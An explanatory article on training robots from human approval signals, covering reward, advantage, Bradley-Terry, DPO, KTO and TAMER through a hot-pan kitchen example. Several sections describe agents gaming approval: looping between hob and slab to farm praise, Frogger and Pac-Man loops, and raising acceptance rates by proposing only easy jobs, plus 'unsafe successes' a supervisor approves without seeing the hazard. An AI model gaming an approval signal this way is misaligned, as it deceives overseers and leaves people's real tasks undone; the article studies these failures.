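# Learning robot behaviour from human approval, and what goes wrong when approval becomes the target

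## What is an approval signal, and where does it enter a robot's decisions?

Learning from human approval is a way of training robots in which a person judges what a robot does, or is about to do, and the robot adjusts its later behaviour to those judgements. This person, who can usually also stop the robot, is the supervisor. An approval signal is any judgement from the supervisor that an action or plan is good or bad. It can be a button press, a score, a correction, or simply no objection. Learning from approval belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries things out and uses a numerical measure of how each attempt went to do better next time. In the textbook case, an engineer writes that measure in advance as a formula. Asking people is appealing because nobody has a good formula for "put things away sensibly in this kitchen", but most people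 recognise it when they see it.

Suppose a robot arm has been told to move a hot pan from the hob next to it to the stone slab by the sink. A supervisor in another room watches through one fixed camera at counter height, which shows the counter from the front but not what is behind the kettle. Before the arm moves, the robot marks on the camera image where it would set the pan down. The supervisor can accept or reject that place, and can stop the arm once it is moving.

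### The vocabulary, applied to the pan

*Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) gives the standard definitions. The state is the situation at one moment, including where the pan, arm and kettle are and how hot the pan is. The robot and the supervisor each observe only part of the state, and not necessarily the same part. An action is one choice the robot makes in a state, such as lowering the pan in a particular place. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. In current robots, it is usually a neural network.

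Reward is the number the learner receives at one step. Return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose the robot gets no reward for lifting or carrying the pan, and a reward of 1 for setting it on the slab. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return counted from the lift is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$, so the lift gets most of the credit for the final placement. With $\gamma = 0$, that return is zero, and only the final movement gets any credit.

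The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The state value $V(s)$ is the return to expect if it just follows its policy. Advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the arm is above the counter, and its policy lowers the pan onto the slab 60% of the time and onto the wooden worktop 40% of the time. If lowering it onto the slab is worth 1 and onto the wood 0, the state is worth 0.6. Lowering onto the slab then has an advantage of +0.4, and lowering onto the wood has an advantage of −0.6. Advantage is relative to what this robot normally does. For a robot that usually drops the pan on the floor, lowering it onto the wood would have a positive advantage, and a supervisor might well say "better!" without meaning that it was good.

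### Proposing, judging, acting, learning

In each round of the loop, the robot's policy takes in the camera images and the instruction and proposes a place for the pan. The supervisor looks at the mark on the screen. If the supervisor accepts the place, the arm moves; if the supervisor rejects it, the robot proposes another. The program stores the state, the proposal and the judgement, and an update makes the policy more likely to repeat accepted choices and less likely to repeat rejected ones on similar counters.

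Supervisors can also judge at other moments, and the timing changes what they are judging. Before execution, the supervisor can refuse an action before it has any physical effect, but has to rely on a prediction. The mark on the picture shows where the pan would end up but not the route it would take. During execution, the supervisor can see the real motion but has to react before it finishes. After a single action, the supervisor can see its effect but can no longer prevent it. After the whole task, the supervisor can inspect the full outcome, but a low score for a scorched counter does not show whether the grip, the route or the landing place was at fault. Working out which earlier step a judgement refers to is called credit assignment.

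Najar and Chetouani divide this timeline in two: guidance informs the robot about future actions and feedback about past ones. Accepting a proposal fits neither half well, because the action is in the future but the robot chose it. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 ways to check a robot's behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead consider what a verdict costs, how early it comes and how often it can be obtained. Human verdicts do badly on cost and frequency, but they can apply to any task and lie closest to what somebody wanted, although people can be inconsistent, according to the survey.

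### The forms a judgement takes

The plainest form is yes or no, which a program typically stores as +1 or −1. A score carries more: Najar and Chetouani describe systems that take any value between −1 and 1, and others in which the teacher can only praise, with "Good!" or "Bravo!", and has no way to express a complaint. Scores can also run along time. Wan and colleagues describe a method named reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve between 0 and 1 for how far along the task seems to be at each frame. People can give such judgements through buttons, speech, gestures or even electrodes on the scalp. (They can also compare two recordings and pick the better one, which yields a preference label instead of an approval.)

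A correction gives the robot more information than a "no", because it includes the right answer, such as "ten centimetres to the left". A takeover goes further still, because the supervisor grabs the controls and steers the pan down, both rejecting what the robot was doing and demonstrating an alternative. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstrations from advice, which they define as signals a teacher can give without performing the task. A takeover combines the two. In HG-DAgger, a method that Wan and colleagues cover, a human driver takes the wheel from a self-driving policy whenever the situation becomes unsafe, and the driver's actions then serve as examples for training the policy.

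Silence is an ambiguous approval signal. Unlike a supervisor who presses "accept", one who lets a countdown run out has accepted only passively, and may have approved, looked away, or been unable to see the problem. The program records the same thing in each case. The moment at which people do step in is informative. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), earlier work by Spencer and colleagues treats it as the border between behaviour the person tolerates and behaviour the person does not. That border can move, since the same source reports an earlier experiment in which people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot looked more competent.

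Someone has to decide how a robot should interpret these signals. An unanswered proposal, for example, could count as +1, as 0 or as missing data. If it counts as +1, the robot will learn to repeat whatever its supervisor failed to notice. In most of the systems that Najar and Chetouani review, designers fix these meanings by hand. A smaller group of systems learns them, for instance by inferring which task would explain the person's signals.

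### Where the judgement enters

A robot can use the same approval signal at any of four stages of its decision-making, and Najar and Chetouani classify methods by the stage at which the signal is used.

The judgement can enter as reward. The program adds the person's number $R^h$ to the engineer's reward $R$, giving $R' = R + R^h$, and then learns as usual. Because an action's value includes the rewards that follow it, praise for setting the pan down also raises the value of lifting it first.

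A robot can treat approval as value, so that "good" means "this action is worth a lot" with its later consequences already counted, and the robot has nothing more to add up. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, two early researchers in this area, did this by setting the discount factor to zero, so that each judgement affected only the action it followed. The choice between reward and value matters because a supervisor who says "good" when the pan leaves the hob may be praising the lift alone, or may be praising it as the start of a sensible plan. Treating approval as value suits the second case but misleads the robot in the first.

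An approval signal can also act on the policy directly, raising or lowering the probability of an action without going through rewards or values. TAMER and COACH, two well-known algorithms for learning from a person's reactions, differ largely in how they interpret the signal.

Finally, the judgement may affect only the current decision. The supervisor rejects a place for the pan, the robot tries another, and the policy doesn't change. An accept button always works at this stage, and the designer decides whether it does anything more. If no program stores the veto, it protects the pan this time, but the robot is just as likely to propose the same spot tomorrow.

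Najar and Chetouani also distinguish between methods that learn directly from each judgement and methods that first build a model of the person. This model is a learned judge that predicts what the supervisor would say about an action, so it can be used when the supervisor is absent. Wan and colleagues find the same substitution throughout robotics, with human comparisons, scores and takeovers used to train a checker that needs less human effort. How well the checker replaces human judgement depends on how much new cases differ from the ones people judged.

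### Approval, success and safety

There are three separate things to ask about the pan. Did the supervisor approve? Did the pan end up on the slab, as instructed? Did anything or anyone come to harm, or into danger of it? It is easy to treat the first answer as a summary of the other two. On this counter it is not:

| Proposed place | Does the supervisor accept it? | Is the pan on the slab? | Is it safe? |
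|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden worktop just in front of the slab | Yes: at counter height the two look alike | No | No: the wood scorches |
| Back of the slab, behind the kettle, against a tea towel | No: the camera does not show that spot | Yes | No: the towel can catch fire |
| Cold ring at the back of the hob | No: the instruction named the slab | No | Yes |

Each place passes exactly one of the tests, and no two places pass the same one. Everyday cases are less clear-cut and probably more worrying. For example, the robot might put the pan in the middle of the slab, in plain view, but on top of the corner of a towel on the far side. The supervisor accepts the placement and the task succeeds, but the towel starts to smoulder.

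In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a run like this an unsafe success. In their opening example, a simulated robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a white bottle rests against the can. The bottle falls over when the robot moves the can, but an ordinary goal check passes the run because the can is on the plate. They sort such hazards by when safety should first have changed the robot's behaviour, and the same categories apply to the pan. If a spoon is balanced across the rim, the robot needs to remove it before the lift. A route over a plastic bottle is a hazard during the move. A pan that sits half off the slab becomes a hazard after the arm lets go. To catch hazards of this last kind, their simulation keeps running for five seconds after the goal is met.

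In simulation, robots often complete a task while breaking safety limits. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored existing robot policies on standard tasks and checked each run against limits on hazards such as contact force, tilting and slipping. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, but 18–28% of their runs broke at least one limit. On a harder set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs did. Some of the limits are strict (pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm is a violation), so a violation does not necessarily mean that somebody would be hurt. No supervisor watched these runs, so the study does not show which of the unsafe ones a person would have accepted.

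### From animal training to vision-language-action models

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine like a child, by pointing things out and naming them. Approval signals come more directly from shaping, in which animal trainers reward closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they want. Dorigo and Colombetti applied shaping to robots in the 1990s. Others then called it interactive reinforcement learning and used it with simulated agents, robot pets and robot arms, where the person's reactions either supplemented or replaced the engineer's reward.

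Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a system that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly generates the commands that move the robot. The definition excludes systems in which a language model only chooses from a set of ready-made skills, such as "grasp" or "place". Those systems matter here too, because they produce a task plan, an ordered list of skills that a supervisor can read and accept before the robot moves.

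According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), developers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further to produce robot actions. The name dates from RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote its actions as if they were words. Most such models for arms and hands now produce a chunk, a short run of future actions, at each step. One of them, π0, can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. At that rate, the robot receives 25 commands in the half second a supervisor might need to hit the stop button, so a "no" during motion almost never refers to a single command.

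Human judgement comes in mainly after the first round of training, once the robot is at work. Kadam and Parsa single out RECAP, a method from Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*. RECAP learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert takeovers. It estimates each action's advantage, or how much better than usual the action is, and trains the policy with that estimate as an extra input, so that the policy can be told to choose better-than-usual actions at work. The robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. On the hardest of these jobs, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, by the developers' own measurements.

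*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the recipe to a humanoid robot for shops. The program labels every human correction as positive, regardless of the advantage it estimates for that correction. This is reasonable if the person taking over knows better than the robot, as is usually the case. But if the pan's supervisor takes the controls and sets the pan down on a towel that the camera does not show, the program still labels that movement as one to repeat.

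## How does approving a robot's action differ from ranking a language model's answers?

The best-known use of human judgement in machine learning is fine-tuning language models, the systems behind chatbots. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, producing a preference label. A supervisor who accepts or rejects a robot's plan provides a different kind of information. The difference is clearest in how a program turns each kind of judgement into numbers.

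### Ranking two answers

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) describes the usual sequence for language models. Developers fine-tune a model that has learned to predict the next word across a large body of text, using examples of good answers, to produce the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other. Comparing answers is easier than scoring them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be sure which of two answers is more accurate.

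The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links these choices to numbers. It assumes that each answer has a hidden value $r$, and that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the gap between the two values:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95, so raters can contradict themselves, but do so less often as the gap widens.

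The reward model is a network trained to assign a value to any answer. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the value of the answer the human chose minus the value of the one they rejected. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer is ahead by 1 and 1.31 when it is behind by 1. Developers still use this recipe unchanged, for instance in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026).

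In the last step, the developers train the language model to score well with the reward model without drifting too far from where it started:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without this term, the model might produce ungrammatical sentences that score higher. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, two answers that started out equally likely and have rewards of 2 and 1 end up at 73% and 27%. Halving $\beta$ changes these to 88% and 12%.

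Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model. It sets an answer's value to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as training makes the answer more likely, and uses that value directly in the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Accepting one plan

Now the supervisor sees a single plan for the hot pan. Suppose the plan has value $V$ and the supervisor has a threshold $c$, below which a plan is not good enough. Allowing for some noise in the judgement,

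$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(V - c)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, because accepting a plan means preferring it to refusing, and $c$ is the value of refusing. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) derive a more general formula from economists' models of consumer choice by adding an outside option, which lets a rater reject every answer on offer. With only one answer on offer, their formula reduces to the one above.

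Take two plans and a threshold of 3:

| Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Chance that A wins the comparison | Chance that A is accepted | Chance that B is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the first row, both plans are bad. Perhaps A leaves the pan half off the slab and B leaves it on the floor. The comparison still produces a winner, and a program can't learn from the label that the supervisor would rather have had neither. The comparison would be the same if both values were 4 higher, even though the situation would be completely different. Rho and Lee note that pairwise labels fix values only up to an arbitrary constant.

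The constant also has no effect on the trained policy, because adding 4 multiplies both probabilities by the same factor before rescaling. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a general version: any bonus that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the preferences or the best policy, but does change how good each answer is relative to a fixed reference point. Losing the constant matters little if a chatbot has to answer anyway. But a robot can leave the pan where it is, and whether it should depends on the constant that comparisons leave out.

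Acceptance has the opposite weakness. In the second row, a supervisor who sees both plans will accept both about 84% of the time, and the program then stores two identical labels. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that reliably detecting which plan people accept more often would take around 230 judgements of each plan, whereas direct comparison would need around 35 judgements to show which they prefer. If both values rise by another 4, supervisors accept each plan more than 99.7% of the time, so an acceptance gives almost no information about which plan is better.

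Ignoring the threshold causes problems in practice. A common technique, best-of-N, generates several answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. On hard prompts, even that answer may be unacceptable. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, presumably because a bigger pool gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad answer. Training with the outside option, and returning nothing when no answer met the threshold, cut these failures by 70%. Rho and Lee also describe a preference dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose raters could mark "Neither response is valid". Its developers removed those cases before training.

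The rate at which people reject proposals is also information, and engineers can lose it by balancing the dataset. Suppose supervisors reject 80% of a robot's proposals, and an engineer discards rejections until the dataset has equal numbers of accepted and rejected proposals. Every learned value then rises by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, according to Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias. This makes Plan A in the first row appear to have a 60% chance of acceptance instead of 27%.

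The threshold for approval also varies. Rho and Lee let it vary with the prompt, because people tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't accept in a factual answer. A robot's supervisor is likely to be stricter about handling a hot pan than a cold one, so two tasks with the same acceptance rate may not have equally good plans.

### Judging something that has not happened yet

The formulas treat both kinds of judgement as made at a desk. In a kitchen, there are further differences.

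A rater can compare two answers to the same prompt, but once a robot puts down a pan, the counter has changed. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) don't rely on pairs because physical interaction is irreversible, which makes it hard to collect good and bad actions from the same starting point. The supervisor instead judges only the action the robot proposes. Accepted and rejected actions then come from different situations, which can mislead a program that learns from them. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for chatbots in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. If a model writes well but codes badly, its thumbs-up will mostly concern writing and its thumbs-down coding, so the two sets of data differ in subject as well as quality. They correct for this by giving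 more weight to thumbs-down on prompts that resemble those that received thumbs-up. A robot's data could be skewed in the same way if most approved actions took place on tidy counters and most rejected ones on crowded counters.

People can reread a language model's rejected answer and decide that the rater was wrong, but a robot doesn't carry out a rejected action, so there is no result to check. Suppose a robot sets hot objects on a slab to keep them off the wood. Supervisors find out about some of the bad placements they accept, because the wood scorches, but they never find out that they refused a good one. If a supervisor always refuses the back of the slab because the kettle blocks the view, the robot may collect a hundred refusals without anyone learning that the spot was clear for ninety of them.

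Mid-task corrections have the same gap. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) divide each interrupted run into the part the robot carried out, the rest of its plan, and what the person did instead. They treat the person's version as better than the rest of the plan, so each interruption produces a pair to compare. This assumption is sensible, and they claim only that the correction is better, not that it is ideal. But nobody has seen the motion ranked as worse, because the robot was stopped before making it.

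When a supervisor approves a plan before the robot executes it, the $V$ in the acceptance formula is the value the supervisor expects the plan to have, not its actual value. Wan and colleagues explain that robots often need approval this early because a single wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware. Someone rating a language model's answer can at least read the whole answer first, although its effects may also become clear only later, as when a reader follows bad medical advice.

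A supervisor's judgement also changes what happens next, whereas a rater's ranking of answers is only recorded. When a supervisor refuses a placement, the arm is still holding a hot pan over the counter, and the next proposal starts from there. Refusing therefore has consequences, and its value can fall. If the pan is on the hob and the oil is starting to smoke, waiting is worse than putting it down in a mediocre place, so $c$ drops and the supervisor accepts a plan they would have refused a minute earlier. A program that assumes a fixed threshold would infer that the plan had improved.

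When a person doesn't respond, designers must decide whether to count that as approval or rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes training a program that suggests code as a person types. If the person does not press Tab within ten seconds, the program records a rejection. Xia and colleagues instead treat silence as approval. Their software gives the robot's own uninterrupted actions the same label as an expert's demonstrations, except for actions just before a takeover. Both rules suit their settings, because a person can ignore a code suggestion without consequence, whereas a robot's operator is supposed to be watching.

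A robot's mistakes during data collection can also do more damage than a language model's. A developer can generate thousands of dangerous answers on purpose, and they hurt nobody if only a rater sees them. A robot that tries out bad placements to learn what people dislike will scorch the worktop, so the data contain few of the failures that would be most useful for training.

There is also much less human feedback data for robots than for language models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports more than 400 million requests a day to its suggestion model, many of them followed by an acceptance or rejection. Xia and colleagues trained on 50 supervised runs per task in their main simulated experiments and 20 on a real arm. Wang and Fitzgerald use a dataset of 876 corrections from 120 people, which is large for its kind.

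### Rankings for robots, thumbs for chatbots

Robots have also learned from comparisons for years, so the division between robots and language models isn't a neat one. Wan and colleagues describe a line of this work that starts with Christiano and colleagues in 2017. In Mehta and Losey (2022), *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, people teach a robot arm by guiding it, pushing it or ranking its attempts. The program turns the guiding and pushing into comparisons too. It makes slightly altered copies of the motion the person showed, and trains the reward model to score the original above the copies.

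In more recent work, another network often makes the comparisons. *VLP* (2025) fits a Bradley-Terry model to videos of robots handling objects, treating a video that matches the instruction as preferred to one that does not. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that reads images and text to make the comparisons, and allows it a third reply, "no preference". Because that reply covers both two good attempts and two terrible ones, it is not an outside option.

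In the other direction, Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that language models can learn from plain approval. They named their method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss against a reference point, and usually feel losses more keenly. Each training example is one answer with one label, desirable or undesirable. As in DPO, the method measures how much training has raised an answer's probability, $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It then assigns a worth to the example:

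$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Training maximizes the average of $v$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, and $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. A desirable answer therefore earns credit only if its probability rises by more than this general drift, which pushes the model to learn what is specific to good answers. Although $z_0$ has the same position as the threshold in the acceptance formula, it is unrelated to what a person will tolerate.

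KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one language model, it stayed ahead even when Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. Most of these tests did not quite use approval data, because the researchers took existing preference data and labelled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, a step they call naive. In the first row of the table above, this would label plan A desirable.

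In KTO, examples on which $r$ is extreme have almost no influence on training, which matters more for robots than for chatbots. This protects the model from mislabelled data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it also risks ignoring examples that are hard but necessary. A single "no" to an action the policy has come to favour strongly looks the same as a labelling error, so training may mostly ignore it even if it is the most important veto.

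Jung and colleagues later simplified the method by training an ordinary classifier to separate thumbs-up from thumbs-down examples. They proved that the classifier's loss is always at least as large as the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss. Like the acceptance formula, their version subtracts a shift from each value, but the shift is the midpoint between the averages for good and bad examples. They also found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on one standard dataset, a weaker result than its inventors had found. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applied KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) drew on it to make reasoning models more factual.

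Companies now train on approvals from ordinary users too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a learned judge built from a million conversations with Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had received a "love" reaction. It gave high scores to warm messages and farewells, and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Cursor's suggestion model learns from acceptances and rejections. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, the model is meant to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. A reward of 3 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection would break even at that point. Plushcap and C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both report that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number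 of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The model seems to have improved mainly by making fewer suggestions, which is welcome in an editor, but a robot could raise its acceptance rate in the same way by proposing only easy jobs.

### Training robot policies on good and bad actions

Xia and colleagues applied these methods to vision-language-action models. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, an openly available model, on demonstrations, then let it control the robot while an operator watched and took over when it got into difficulty. The program labels the operator's actions as good and the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as bad. At 20 actions a second, the rate of their real-world demonstrations, the bad label covers the half second before the takeover, whatever the original mistake was.

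Training then follows KTO, except that the program converts OpenVLA's output tokens back into movements and measures the distance between what the policy would do and what the data contain. It does this because each token stands for a small range of motion, and an ordinary language-model loss treats a nearly right token as no better than one that is far off. Good actions count for more when the policy is far from them, and bad actions count for more when it is close to them.

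The success rates on four simulated tasks were:

| Method | Coffee | Stacking three blocks | Three-piece assembly | Square onto peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44% | 46% | 44% | 28% |
| Imitating demonstrations and corrections | 42% | 50% | 36% | 28% |
| DPO | 52% | 46% | 28% | 22% |
| KTO | 48% | 52% | 46% | 32% |
| Xia and colleagues | 60% | 54% | 46% | 32% |

Learning from bad actions as well as good ones seems to help, since imitation alone barely changed the policy's performance. The advantage over plain KTO, however, comes almost entirely from the coffee task. DPO did worst on average, but this was not a fair test of learning from real comparisons. The data had no natural pairs, so the researchers made the losing actions by adding random noise to the policy's own actions. Such noise does not closely resemble a robot's real mistakes.

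On a real robot arm that had to fit a square onto a stick, the method raised the success rate from 65% to 85%. When the stick had moved, the rate rose from 25% to 55%. Each condition had 20 trials, so these gains amount to four and six more successes. Xia and colleagues measured whether the task succeeded and how often people had to step in, but not whether the successful runs were safe.

Other methods still learn from paired comparisons but don't need a person to judge them. *GRAPE* compares whole successful and failed runs, though Xia and colleagues object that it needs paired runs under the same conditions, which real settings rarely offer. *VISTA* (2026) uses preference optimisation on track-following to tie a model's actions more closely to what its camera shows. In *NORA-1.5* (2025), a program ranks actions by how close they are to an expert's, and by how well they serve the goal according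 to a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. DPO on these rankings did better than imitation alone on two sets of simulated tasks. A world model partly fills in the missing outcome, because it can estimate where the losing action would have led without anyone carrying it out. But the resulting label is a prediction, and a world model trained without examples of towels catching fire will not mark down the placement that starts such a fire.

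## How does a robot turn approval and disapproval into behaviour?

The methods that train today's robot policies on good and bad actions mostly use recordings, after the robot has stopped. In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers studied a more direct method, in which a person watches a robot or a game character and presses one button for "good" and another for "bad" while the program learns. Each press gives the program only a number and a time, so someone has to decide what the number measures. If the program treats it as ordinary reward to be added up, which is the obvious choice, the robot can learn never to finish its job.

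### Adding up praise

Suppose a supervisor says "good" after each of three steps: the arm lifts the pan off the hob, carries it to the slab, and sets it down, which ends the task. If the arm takes the pan back to the hob instead of setting it down, the supervisor says "bad". Each judgement is sensible. But if the program stores them as +1 and −1 and trains the robot to maximise its total reward, the robot can do better by never setting the pan down. Each lap from the hob to the slab and back brings two +1s and one −1, a net gain of 1, and the arm can always make another lap.

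Setting the pan down straight away brings 3. Without discounting, endless laps bring an unlimited amount. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the two totals are:

$$\text{finish: } 1+\gamma+\gamma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{circle for ever: } \frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing is worth 2.71 and circling 4.02. At $\gamma = 0.5$, finishing is worth 1.75 and circling 1.43. Circling becomes worth more than finishing when $\gamma$ rises above about 0.81, so a robot that gives enough weight to future reward carries the pan back and forth forever instead of putting it down.

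The supervisor could prevent this with a final reward worth more than 2.6 ordinary praises at $\gamma = 0.9$, or about 33 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Doubling the scolding would also work. Either way, the supervisor has to design a reward scheme and check it for loopholes, instead of just saying what was good.

Such loops have occurred in experiments. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), added simulated human feedback to the score in two small video games. In Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road, the frog could get stuck in an endless loop if each judgement was worth more than 1 point and feedback was rare or unreliable, even though reaching the other side was worth 500. In Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came close and drove him away.

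Real people might still avoid giving feedback of this kind. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), tested this by asking 39 people recruited online to train cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. In each trial, a dog took one step, and the participant responded using a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats. There were 24 trials, one for every possible step, so the responses gave a full table of each person's rewards and punishments.

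For 36 of the 39 people, the table contained a loop that a treat-seeking dog could exploit. The researchers counted a loop that included a scolding or a shock only if the same person had said that a dog would find the trade worthwhile. One long loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20, on a scale where a single step could earn at most 1. The result hardly changed in a repeat with 80 people, whether the slider ran from shocks to biscuits or from harsh scolding to strong praise.

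Each dog in these trials took only one step, so nobody saw a dog run in circles. Ho and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which people taught first a single dog that improved over time, and then learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. People still strongly tended to use reward as communication. They used it to mean "that was the right step" and expected the learner to work out what they wanted, as a child does when given a sweet for using the toilet.

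However, only 15 of the 39 people clearly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, apparently because being on the path was allowed. A program that treats each response as a judgement of the step would learn from these 16 people that walking away from the house is fine.

### How far ahead should the robot look?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) calls these loops positive circuits and traces them to people's habit of praising more than they scold. Their longer study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), points out that designers had already been working around the problem without naming it. Engineers who write their own reward formula rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9, but most earlier systems that learned from human reward used values between 0.7 and 0.9.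 One system for controlling a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

Knox and Stone tested different discount factors ($\gamma$), which set how much a robot values future reward, with people who trained a simulated robot to cross a 30-square maze by pressing a key for +1 or −1. The robots did best when $\gamma$ was low, and their performance fell sharply as $\gamma$ approached 1. Of the trainers, 86.6% created positive circuits, which are loops of behaviour that a robot can repeat for a net gain in reward. At high $\gamma$, the robots that performed well were those whose trainers had been most negative.

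The same study also found a partial remedy. In the original maze, reaching the goal ended the attempt, so the praise stopped too. Knox and Stone changed the program so that reaching the goal took the robot back to the start, where it could keep accumulating reward. In the pan example, this is like having another hot pan waiting on the hob. Finishing a job now brings 3 every three moves, while a pointless lap brings 1, so finishing earns more even for a robot that looks far ahead. In the changed maze, performance was generally high for every discount factor below 1.

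A far-sighted robot has an advantage if it can avoid the loops. In tests, it could learn where the goal was as well as which way to turn at each corner, which helps if something blocks the usual route. But the program recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move. When it mainly updated squares near the robot, as most practical algorithms do, performance fell again. A kitchen has far more than 30 possible states, so this remedy may not work there.

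### Predicting the supervisor's judgement

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) removes the loops by setting $\gamma$ to zero. At each moment, the robot takes the action it predicts the supervisor will approve of most. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) justify this by arguing that people already consider later consequences when they judge an action. A draughts teacher, for example, will object to a move that will lose the game even if it loses no piece immediately. TAMER therefore treats approval as a judgement of an action's long-term value rather than as an immediate reward.

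The program keeps a model $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the judgement that action $a$ will receive in state $s$. At every step, it checks whether the person has pressed a button. If so, it compares the feedback $h$ with its prediction and moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)$$

The robot then looks at the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for lowering the pan onto the slab, and the supervisor presses "good", worth 1. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.2, the prediction rises to 0.6. If the supervisor presses nothing, the basic version doesn't change the model. The robot doesn't need to experiment at random, because the supervisor can make it try something else by scolding it.

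People also take time to react, so they press the button after the action they are judging. TAMER divides the credit for each press among recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the person was reacting to each one. A common choice is to treat every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely. If the supervisor presses "good" half a second after the robot switches from turning to moving forward, the turn and the forward movement each get half the credit.

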